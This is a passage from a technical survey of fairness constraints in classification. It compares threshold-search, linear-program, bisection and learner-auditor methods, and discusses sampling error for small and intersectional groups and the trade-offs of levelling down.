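OxonFair also takes 0.6 seconds to train its one model. With training included, it was about 30 times as fast as Fairlearn for two groups but only slightly faster for five. Adding the fifth group multiplied OxonFair's search time by 54. If adding a sixth did the same, the search would take about 39 minutes, while Fairlearn would probably still take a minute or two.

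Fairlearn's and OxonFair's accuracies differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. Fairlearn had lower disparity with two and three groups, and OxonFair with four and five. OxonFair's standard measures of difference are averages over pairs of groups, as in APFEx, so a developer with many groups may prefer its maximum difference.

OxonFair's speed advantage is larger if the developer wants a whole frontier, because one search produces all of it. With five groups, exponentiated gradient would take nearly eight minutes for ten tolerances at 47 seconds each. The 10,000 training runs of a five-group multiplier grid would take 100 minutes at 0.6 seconds each.

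### Fairness that disappears on new data

Fairness enforced on training data can disappear on test data. Delaney and colleagues showed this with three learning algorithms at their default settings. They used Fairlearn to enforce equal opportunity on the training data and OxonFair to enforce it on separate validation data. In the medical example, the groups were defined by sex. The fairness gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups.

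| Learner and data | Fairlearn gap, training | Fairlearn gap, test | OxonFair gap, validation | OxonFair gap, test | Test accuracy, Fairlearn / OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 81% / 81% |
| Random forest, Adult | 0% | 7.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 86% / 86% |
| XGBoost, heart attacks | 0% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 89% / 87% |

All three of Fairlearn's models were 100% accurate on the training data. A perfect classifier never violates equal opportunity, so the method had nothing to correct. The errors, and the differences between groups, appear only on people outside the training data. Searching for thresholds on validation data avoids this problem because the model has not memorised those cases.

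The default settings exaggerate the problem. When the experimenters required at least 20 training cases in each leaf of a random forest's trees, errors on the training, validation and test data were broadly similar. They had also made the heart attack data unfair by dropping half of the men without complications. The problem is harder to avoid with large neural networks, because their training error often falls to zero.

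Setting aside validation data also leaves fewer cases for training. On the small COMPAS data set, the experimenters chose OxonFair's thresholds on the training data instead.

### A linear program for equalised odds

Cruz and Hardt avoid the exponential search for equalised odds by turning the choice of thresholds into a linear program. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate x and a true positive rate y, which is one point on a plot. Randomising between thresholds extends these points to a convex region. The program picks one point per group to minimise

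Σ_s [P(s, Y = 0) · x_s + P(s, Y = 1) · (1 − y_s)],

where P(s, Y = y) is the share of all people who belong to group s and have the label y. The first term counts false positives and the second counts false negatives. For every pair of groups, the two values of x may differ by at most r, and so may the two values of y. (Here r limits the gap between two groups, not the distance from the overall rate.)

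Each extra group adds two unknowns and some constraints instead of multiplying the number of combinations. With eight groups, there are 16 unknowns and 28 pairs of groups, with four inequalities per pair. The formulation accepts any number of groups, and Cruz and Hardt tested it with two and four. The earlier linear program of Hardt and colleagues uses yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes it for two groups, where the four unknowns are the chances of a positive answer for each combination of group and original prediction.

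At r = 0, all groups must share one point, and reaching it may require randomising decisions in a way that makes them worse for all but one group. A small tolerance can remove the need to randomise. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of 0.05 let every group use its best available trade-offs without randomisation.

Delaney and colleagues timed both methods on US census survey data with four racial groups. They gave OxonFair two thresholds per group, eight in all, to make it competitive on equalised odds. The linear program took 3 seconds for one tolerance. Computing the complete frontier took 4 minutes 49 seconds with Cruz and Hardt's code and 1 minute 18 seconds with OxonFair. At 3 seconds per tolerance, a developer who needs only ten or twenty points on the curve would still finish sooner with the linear program.

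OxonFair can also replace the lottery with a fixed rule that uses two thresholds per group, one for people the original classifier accepts and one for people it rejects. On validation data, this worked about as well as randomising. But the rule can reject someone with a score of 0.55 and accept someone in the same group with a score of 0.45, which may be as hard to justify as a lottery.

### Bisection on one multiplier

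With two groups, a single multiplier determines both thresholds under demographic parity. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this to estimate the best frontier that any classifier could achieve. Their data are soft labels, the probability that each case is positive, together with each case's group. If the ordinary classifier favours group 1, the thresholds are

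1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for group 0,

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. In the 80/20 example, λ = 0.08 gives the same thresholds of 55% and 30% as before. For equal opportunity, the thresholds are

1/(2 − λ/π₁₁) and 1/(2 + λ/π₁₀),

where π₁₁ and π₁₀ are the shares of the population with a positive label in groups 1 and 0.

Raising λ never increases group 1's advantage, so the search can proceed by bisection. It tries the middle of the range, continues in the upper half if group 1 still has too large an advantage, and continues in the lower half if the advantage has reversed too far. Sharma and colleagues prove that under demographic parity λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share. For the 80/20 example, ten halvings narrow the range from 0.8 to less than 0.001, and each takes one pass through the data. (Their printed pseudocode keeps the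 wrong half when the advantage is too large, so anyone who implements it should check the direction.)

They tested the method on artificial data, on images that about 50 people had labelled, and on Adult, where a logistic regression supplied the probabilities. Its frontier had lower error than those of exponentiated gradient, OxonFair and the Fairret penalties at the same disparity, as an estimate of the theoretical limit should. On Adult, however, the estimated limit is only as reliable as the logistic regression's probabilities.

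Bisection does not extend directly to more than two groups, because K groups have K − 1 free multipliers and so there is no single direction to search. A developer can still avoid a grid by updating the multipliers as exponentiated gradient does, but computing new thresholds at each update instead of retraining the model. Fifty updates would then require fifty passes through a list of scores. This works best when the scores are accurate probabilities, because the formula uses them, rather than measured error rates, to set the thresholds.

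### Training a model for later adjustment

A threshold search uses the model's scores as they are, but *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* trains the model so that its scores suit the later threshold adjustment. The method handles two groups and chooses the thresholds by bisection after training. This takes about log n passes through n cases, or n log n steps.

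The training objective comes from a formula for accuracy:

accuracy at tolerance δ = accuracy at exact parity + average of |2η − 1| over the people whose decisions change,

where η is a person's probability of a positive label and everyone whose decision stays the same counts as zero. The quantity |2η − 1| is the accuracy gained by reverting to the more likely answer. As the tolerance loosens, the thresholds move away from their values at exact parity, and the people with scores closest to those values are the first to get their original decisions back. The method therefore trains the network to place the people affected near the parity thresholds while still predicting labels well.

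On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, the adjustable model took 2,980 seconds to train and about 0.05 seconds to switch to a new tolerance. An ordinary model used with the same threshold search took 1,780 seconds to train. EPO, a multi-objective gradient method, needed 4,580 seconds for each tolerance, so ten points on the frontier would take almost 13 hours, compared with about 50 minutes for the adjustable model.

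The paper compares whole frontiers by the area of the accuracy-disparity plot that they dominate, where larger is better.

| Data | Adjustable model | Ordinary training, then thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

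FairBiNN, which trains separate layers of a network for accuracy and fairness, also needs a new model for each trade-off. It clearly outperformed ordinary training on CelebA, but its advantage on Adult was 0.016, less than half the standard deviation between runs, so a developer with tabular data may gain little from it.

The paper attributes the two-group limit to the loss of simple thresholds when there are more classes or intersecting groups. But for yes-or-no decisions with known groups, the swapping argument still gives one threshold per group. The difficulty with more than two groups is that a single number no longer determines all the thresholds.

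### When the group is unknown

Unlike exponentiated gradient and grid search, threshold methods need each person's group, or an estimate of it, at prediction time. OxonFair can use a second classifier to predict the group. It sets thresholds by predicted group but keeps the running counts by true group, so it still measures the disparity between true groups. It can also put people in a separate "don't know" group, with its own threshold, when the second classifier gives no group a score of at least 2/3. This improved the results on COMPAS.

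Thresholds are less effective when the second classifier guesses people's groups wrong. Suppose it identifies 80% of each of two equally large groups correctly. If the developer raises the selection rate of the people it places in group b by 10 percentage points, and the change affects members of both true groups equally, the selection rate rises by 8 points for the true group b and by 2 points for the true group a. The gap between the groups narrows by only 6 points.

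On COMPAS with three guessed racial groups, Delaney and colleagues limited the demographic parity gap to 2.5 percentage points on the training data. On test data, the gap fell only from 14.9 to 9.7 points, and accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.1%. The smallest group had 350 people in the test set, so sampling error may account for part of the remaining gap.

OxonFair can also weight the thresholds by the estimated probability of each group instead of using a single guessed group. The search then cannot use running counts, and on Adult it took 1.2 seconds with two groups, 22.4 with three and 411 with four. The weighting is useful mainly for neural networks. If the network's last layer computes both a score f(x) and group estimates g(x), the decision rule f(x) − t·g(x) ≥ 0 is linear in the features from the rest of the network. The developer can therefore merge the two outputs into one and get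 a network of the original size that does not need the group as an input.

On 14 CelebA attributes unrelated to gender, this reduced the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from 16.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.8%. The next-best method in that comparison, which trains a separate classifier for each gender, left a gap of 7.8 points.

### Legal objections and poor scores

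With group-specific thresholds, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Delaney and colleagues call this a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons in many situations. Merging the thresholds into a network removes the explicit group input, but the network still adjusts its decisions based on an estimate of each applicant's group.

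Methods that retrain the model can have much the same effect as separate thresholds, but less visibly. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a method that changes training produced group-specific thresholds without access to the protected attribute. An organisation that objects to separate thresholds on principle should therefore check how a reweighted model treats people with similar prospects in different groups.

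Even where an organisation may not deploy thresholds, a threshold frontier gives a quick estimate of how much disparity a less discriminatory alternative could remove for a given loss of accuracy. Wilms and Heitz show that locating the frontier requires only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, not an accurate prediction for every individual.

Delaney and colleagues also strongly advise against enforcing equalised odds in practice, because it can lower both the true positive rate and the true negative rate of the groups that the model serves better. They prefer setting a minimum standard for every group. When they required the classifier to find at least 90% of positive cases in both gender groups, OxonFair's average accuracy over 26 CelebA attributes was 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary model whose single threshold was lowered for everyone.

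Thresholds cannot fix a poor ranking. If the model gives qualified and unqualified members of a small group nearly the same scores, any threshold will accept or reject them together, whereas retraining with more weight on that group might separate them. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a trained model is close to optimal for equalised odds if its scores are close to the true probabilities, as measured by squared error. Cruz and Hardt note that others have constructed counterexamples for other losses and predictors, but these did not seem to arise in their data. They suggest that methods such as gradient boosting already produce nearly optimal scores on tabular data, but they did not test images or text.

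## Small and overlapping groups

Exponentiated gradient, multiple-gradient descent and threshold searches all reduce the computation needed to equalize the rates measured for different groups in a data set, but they don't make those measurements more accurate. In a group of 100 people, the measured selection rate can easily be 5 or 10 percentage points away from the true one, so a classifier that meets a strict tolerance on the data may exceed it by a wide margin on new people.

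### Each group depends on its own sample

Agarwal and colleagues trace the error in their method to three sources. Two come from the optimisation: the cap B on the multipliers and the duality gap ν at which the algorithm stops. More iterations can make both as small as the developer likes. The third is sampling error, which they call "unavoidable". For demographic parity and most families of classifiers, their second theorem gives these bounds:

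error ≤ lowest possible error + 2ν + a term of order 1/√n

size of group a's violation ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B + a term of order 1/√n_a

Here n is the number of training examples and n_a is the number from group a. Every example helps estimate the error, but only members of group a help estimate that group's selection rate. Adding a million people from other groups therefore tightens the bound on the error but barely changes the bound on group a's selection rate. Under equalised odds, n_a includes only the group's members with a given true label, so a group of 1,000 with 10% positive labels has 100 people for estimating its true positive rate.

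The theorem also requires a looser tolerance for smaller groups. With two groups and a 96% chance that the bounds hold, the tolerance must be at least 3.7/√n_a, which is 0.12 for a group of 1,000 people and 0.37 for a group of 100. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 139,000 people in each group. These are worst-case figures, but ordinary sampling error is also large. The standard error of a selection rate r is √(r(1 − r)/n_a). The table assumes a true rate of 0.5 both for the group and for everyone.

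| People in the group | Standard error | Range of 95% of measured rates | Chance that a perfectly fair classifier appears to break a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 4% |

With 1,000 people or fewer, a developer cannot check whether a classifier meets a tolerance of 0.01. Many groups make this harder, because the worst measured violation is the largest of many noisy estimates. Even if a classifier treats 16 groups of 100 people identically, the worst measured violation will typically be about 0.10.

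*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows how much tiny groups can distort a result. The study applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a threshold for each group, to data from seven sources. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When every group was counted, the thresholds seemed to widen logistic regression's selection-rate gap from 0.545 to 0.714. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the same thresholds narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Across all the data, 14 combinations of model and data set started with a gap above 0.2. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of them when every group was counted and in 13 when the small groups were excluded.

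Setting a minimum group size removes the noise but excludes people in smaller groups from the check. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects both to metrics that combine meaningless estimates for tiny groups and to metrics that "lower the fairness bar" to make estimation possible. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian one for very small groups. Bayesian estimates combine the data with a prior assumption, which can largely determine the result when data are scarce. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier Bayesian measure whose value depends on the prior's setting when there are many protected attributes.

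### Choosing among many candidates

A developer who compares thousands of classifiers on the same small validation group will tend to pick one that looks fair by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidates all truly select 60% of a group and 50% of people overall. With 100 members of the group in the validation data, each candidate has about a 3% chance of a measured rate between 49% and 51%. If the sampling errors were independent, about 32 candidates would appear to meet a tolerance of 0.01, although each has a true violation of 0.10. Real candidates often make similar predictions for the same people, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

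This kind of luck can affect the whole frontier. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that models on the frontier for validation data may not be on it for test data. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a search on sample data can approximate every model on the true frontier, but that some models it finds may be close to a true frontier model on only some of the objectives. A classifier may therefore be as accurate as it appears on the sample but less fair.

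*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) defines the fairness generalisation error as the difference between a model's unfairness in the population and on its training data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) finds that, for two groups, this error depends on 1/p₀ + 1/p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. This factor is 4 for equal groups and 101 if one group makes up 1% of the population.

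Separate validation data helped OxonFair avoid overfitting, but it stops being an independent check once the developer has used it to choose among many models. The final classifier should be tested on data from people who were not included in training or selection. The same applies in a discrimination case, where *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that a proposed alternative should count only if it can reasonably be projected to be as accurate and significantly less unequal in future. Practitioners normally judge this on held-out data. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) likewise distinguishes the chosen model's true disparity from its measured disparity. It proposes that a firm keep training new models as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

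### When there are too many groups to list

Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 combined groups, with an average of 48 people per group in a data set the size of Adult. If groups can leave some attributes unspecified, such as women over 60 of any race, there are 59,049 groups. The software for one benchmark discussed earlier can define up to 5.7 billion groups. The iteration bound for exponentiated gradient grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but each iteration has to measure every group and update its multipliers.

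Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, avoid the list by searching for the worst-treated group in each round. They call unfairness that appears only in combined groups "fairness gerrymandering". They require every group in a chosen family to satisfy

(the group's share of the population) × (the gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ.

When the rate is the false positive rate, the share counts only members whose true label is 0.

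Multiplying by the group's share gives small groups little protection. With γ = 0.005, a group with a 10% share may differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points, and a group with a 1% share by 50. A group with a share of 0.5% or less can never break the limit. Kearns and colleagues accept this because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. In a sample of 10,000, the rate for a group of 100 has a standard error of about 0.05, but its weighted violation has a standard error of only 0.0005. The sample therefore needs to be large enough overall rather than within each group, although weighting does not reduce the uncertainty about how the classifier treats that group's members.

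The family of groups also has to be limited. Otherwise the people the classifier gets wrong would count as a group, and every imperfect classifier would be unfair to them. Kearns and colleagues limit the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many ways its rules can divide a set of people.

### The learner-auditor game

The game has two players, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that looks for unfairness. The version in the experiments works as follows:

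1. The learner trains a classifier that minimises error plus the average of the auditor's penalties so far.
2. The auditor takes the average of all the classifiers so far and searches for the group with the largest weighted violation.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for that group. Otherwise it adds nothing.
4. The players repeat these steps, and the result is a randomised classifier that draws each trained classifier with equal probability.

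The auditor's search is a classification problem that uses only the protected attributes. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 20%. Each person with a true label of 0 scores +0.8 if the learner's classifier accepts them and −0.2 if it rejects them, and the auditor searches for a rule that selects a group with the highest total score. If a group contains 100 such people and the classifier accepts 45, the total is 45 × 0.8 − 55 × 0.2 = 25. In a data set of 1,000 people, this gives a weighted violation of 0.025, which is the 100 people's 10% share of the data times the 25-percentage-point gap between their 45% false positive rate and the overall 20%. A second search with the signs reversed finds groups with unusually few false positives.

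Kearns and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version, which adds random noise to the learner's costs, gets within any chosen ν of the lowest possible error in polynomial time, assuming both players always find the best answer to their classification problems. It needs 4√n · ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds, where n is the number of records and δ is the allowed chance of failure. This formula does not depend on the number of groups, but with 1,994 records, ν = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 66 billion rounds. The simpler version has a guarantee only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

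Kearns and colleagues prove that the auditor's task of finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats guessing when no rule in the family fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every distribution of data, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Practical learning algorithms often succeed anyway, and the experiments use linear regression for both players. But an unfairly treated group may still exist even if such an auditor finds none.

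### Results on four data sets

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the game on false positive rates. Their main data set describes 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. Its 18 protected attributes are mostly racial percentages and incomes, so the groups are made up of communities, not individuals. The game reduced the worst weighted violation from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a group with a 10% share, that would mean a reduction from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The error rose from 12% to 16%, compared with 30% for always predicting a low rate.

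The auditor was checked with an exhaustive search over 400 groups defined by two attributes. At first, 61% of the groups had a weighted violation above 0.02. After 1,300 rounds, no group's weighted violation exceeded 0.0028.

They also trained classifiers that satisfied constraints on each protected attribute separately, using a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. On three of the four data sets, these classifiers were much less fair to combined groups than the game's classifiers. On the fourth, which covered law school students, constraints on single attributes achieved almost the same result. On data about 396 students, the game removed all measured unfairness and added about two percentage points of error, while the single-attribute method never reduced unfairness below 0.002 and added more than three points.

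The law school runs converged within thousands of rounds, but the runs on a sample of 2,021 Adult records were still oscillating after about 180,000. All the results come from the training data. With only 396 students and five protected attributes, a measured violation of zero is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would treat new students.

### Who gains when the gaps close

Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups only by making the better-off group worse off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tests for this in four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. The groups were combinations of race and sex with at least 25 people each in the test data. Equalised-odds thresholds narrowed the gap between these groups by 8.7 percentage points, but lowered both overall accuracy and the worst-off group's accuracy by 13.3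 points.

Part of that loss arises because the threshold method maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, while the other methods maximised ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off group. The worst-off group did worse by either measure. Tomar attributes this to equalised odds itself, which holds every group to the rates achievable for the group the model predicts least well.

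Tomar also found that when a method narrowed a race gap or a sex gap by at least one percentage point, it made things worse for the combined groups in 69.9% of cases. However, two ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random seeds produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Excluding the threshold method, the rate was 46.9%, below this baseline. The threshold method's rate was 94.2%, but it fell to 61.7% among the few versions whose accuracy was within one point of the ordinary classifier's, and the confidence interval for that rate includes the baseline. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest for the less accurate versions, which a careful developer would already have rejected.

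On the lending data in Narla's study, an ordinary model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. The thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97 by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Here too, the thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which probably explains some of the increase.

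Other recent studies confirm that training can narrow gaps between combined groups. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) used a penalty covering several attributes to bring predicted reoffending rates on COMPAS close together across combinations of gender and ethnicity. *MIFair* (2026) found that gaps on Adult shrank towards zero as its penalty increased, but the method worked less well for under-represented groups, whose probability estimates were less reliable. But in *FairSelect* (2026), which used synthetic and clinical data, only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and many had no effect or widened the gaps between subgroups.

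The gap between groups can be small even if no group is better off. Mondal and colleagues report gaps at or near zero for APFEx, but on one data set accuracy fell from 83% to 76%. Developers should therefore report each group's error rates before and after the intervention, as well as the gap.

### Three meanings of "scales poorly"

A method can scale poorly because it takes too much computing time, needs too much data, or leaves people with too many compromises to compare. The table shows how each of these grows under demographic parity. It assumes a grid with 10 values per axis, equal-sized groups with a standard error of 0.01 each, and the earlier minimum of four classifiers per free violation to cover the group-by-group frontier.

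| Groups | Training runs for a full grid | People needed | Compromises to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 64 |
| 8 | 10 million | 20,000 | 16,384 |
| 16 | 10^15 | 40,000 | 1.1 billion |

Exponentiated gradient greatly reduces the computing time but does not change the other two columns. The amount of data needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs 250,000 people to include 2,500 of its members, however many other groups there are. Oversampling small groups requires far fewer people. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes that estimating the largest disparity requires reliable information about every group.

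Some measures need less data. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes one whose sample requirement grows only linearly with the number of protected attributes. It compares each group's share of two populations, such as accepted and rejected applicants, so very small groups have little influence on the result.

Faster training and more data don't make it easier to choose among the compromises. Kearns and colleagues call the choice a policy question for domain experts and the people affected, who may decide differently for online advertising than for criminal sentencing. With eight groups there are 16,384 compromises, and a committee that spent one minute on each would need about 34 eight-hour days.

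Plotting error against the worst violation reduces the choice to about ten points on a curve, but someone must first define the worst violation. If each violation is weighted by group size, a gap of 40 percentage points for 1% of the population counts the same as a gap of 2 points for 20%.
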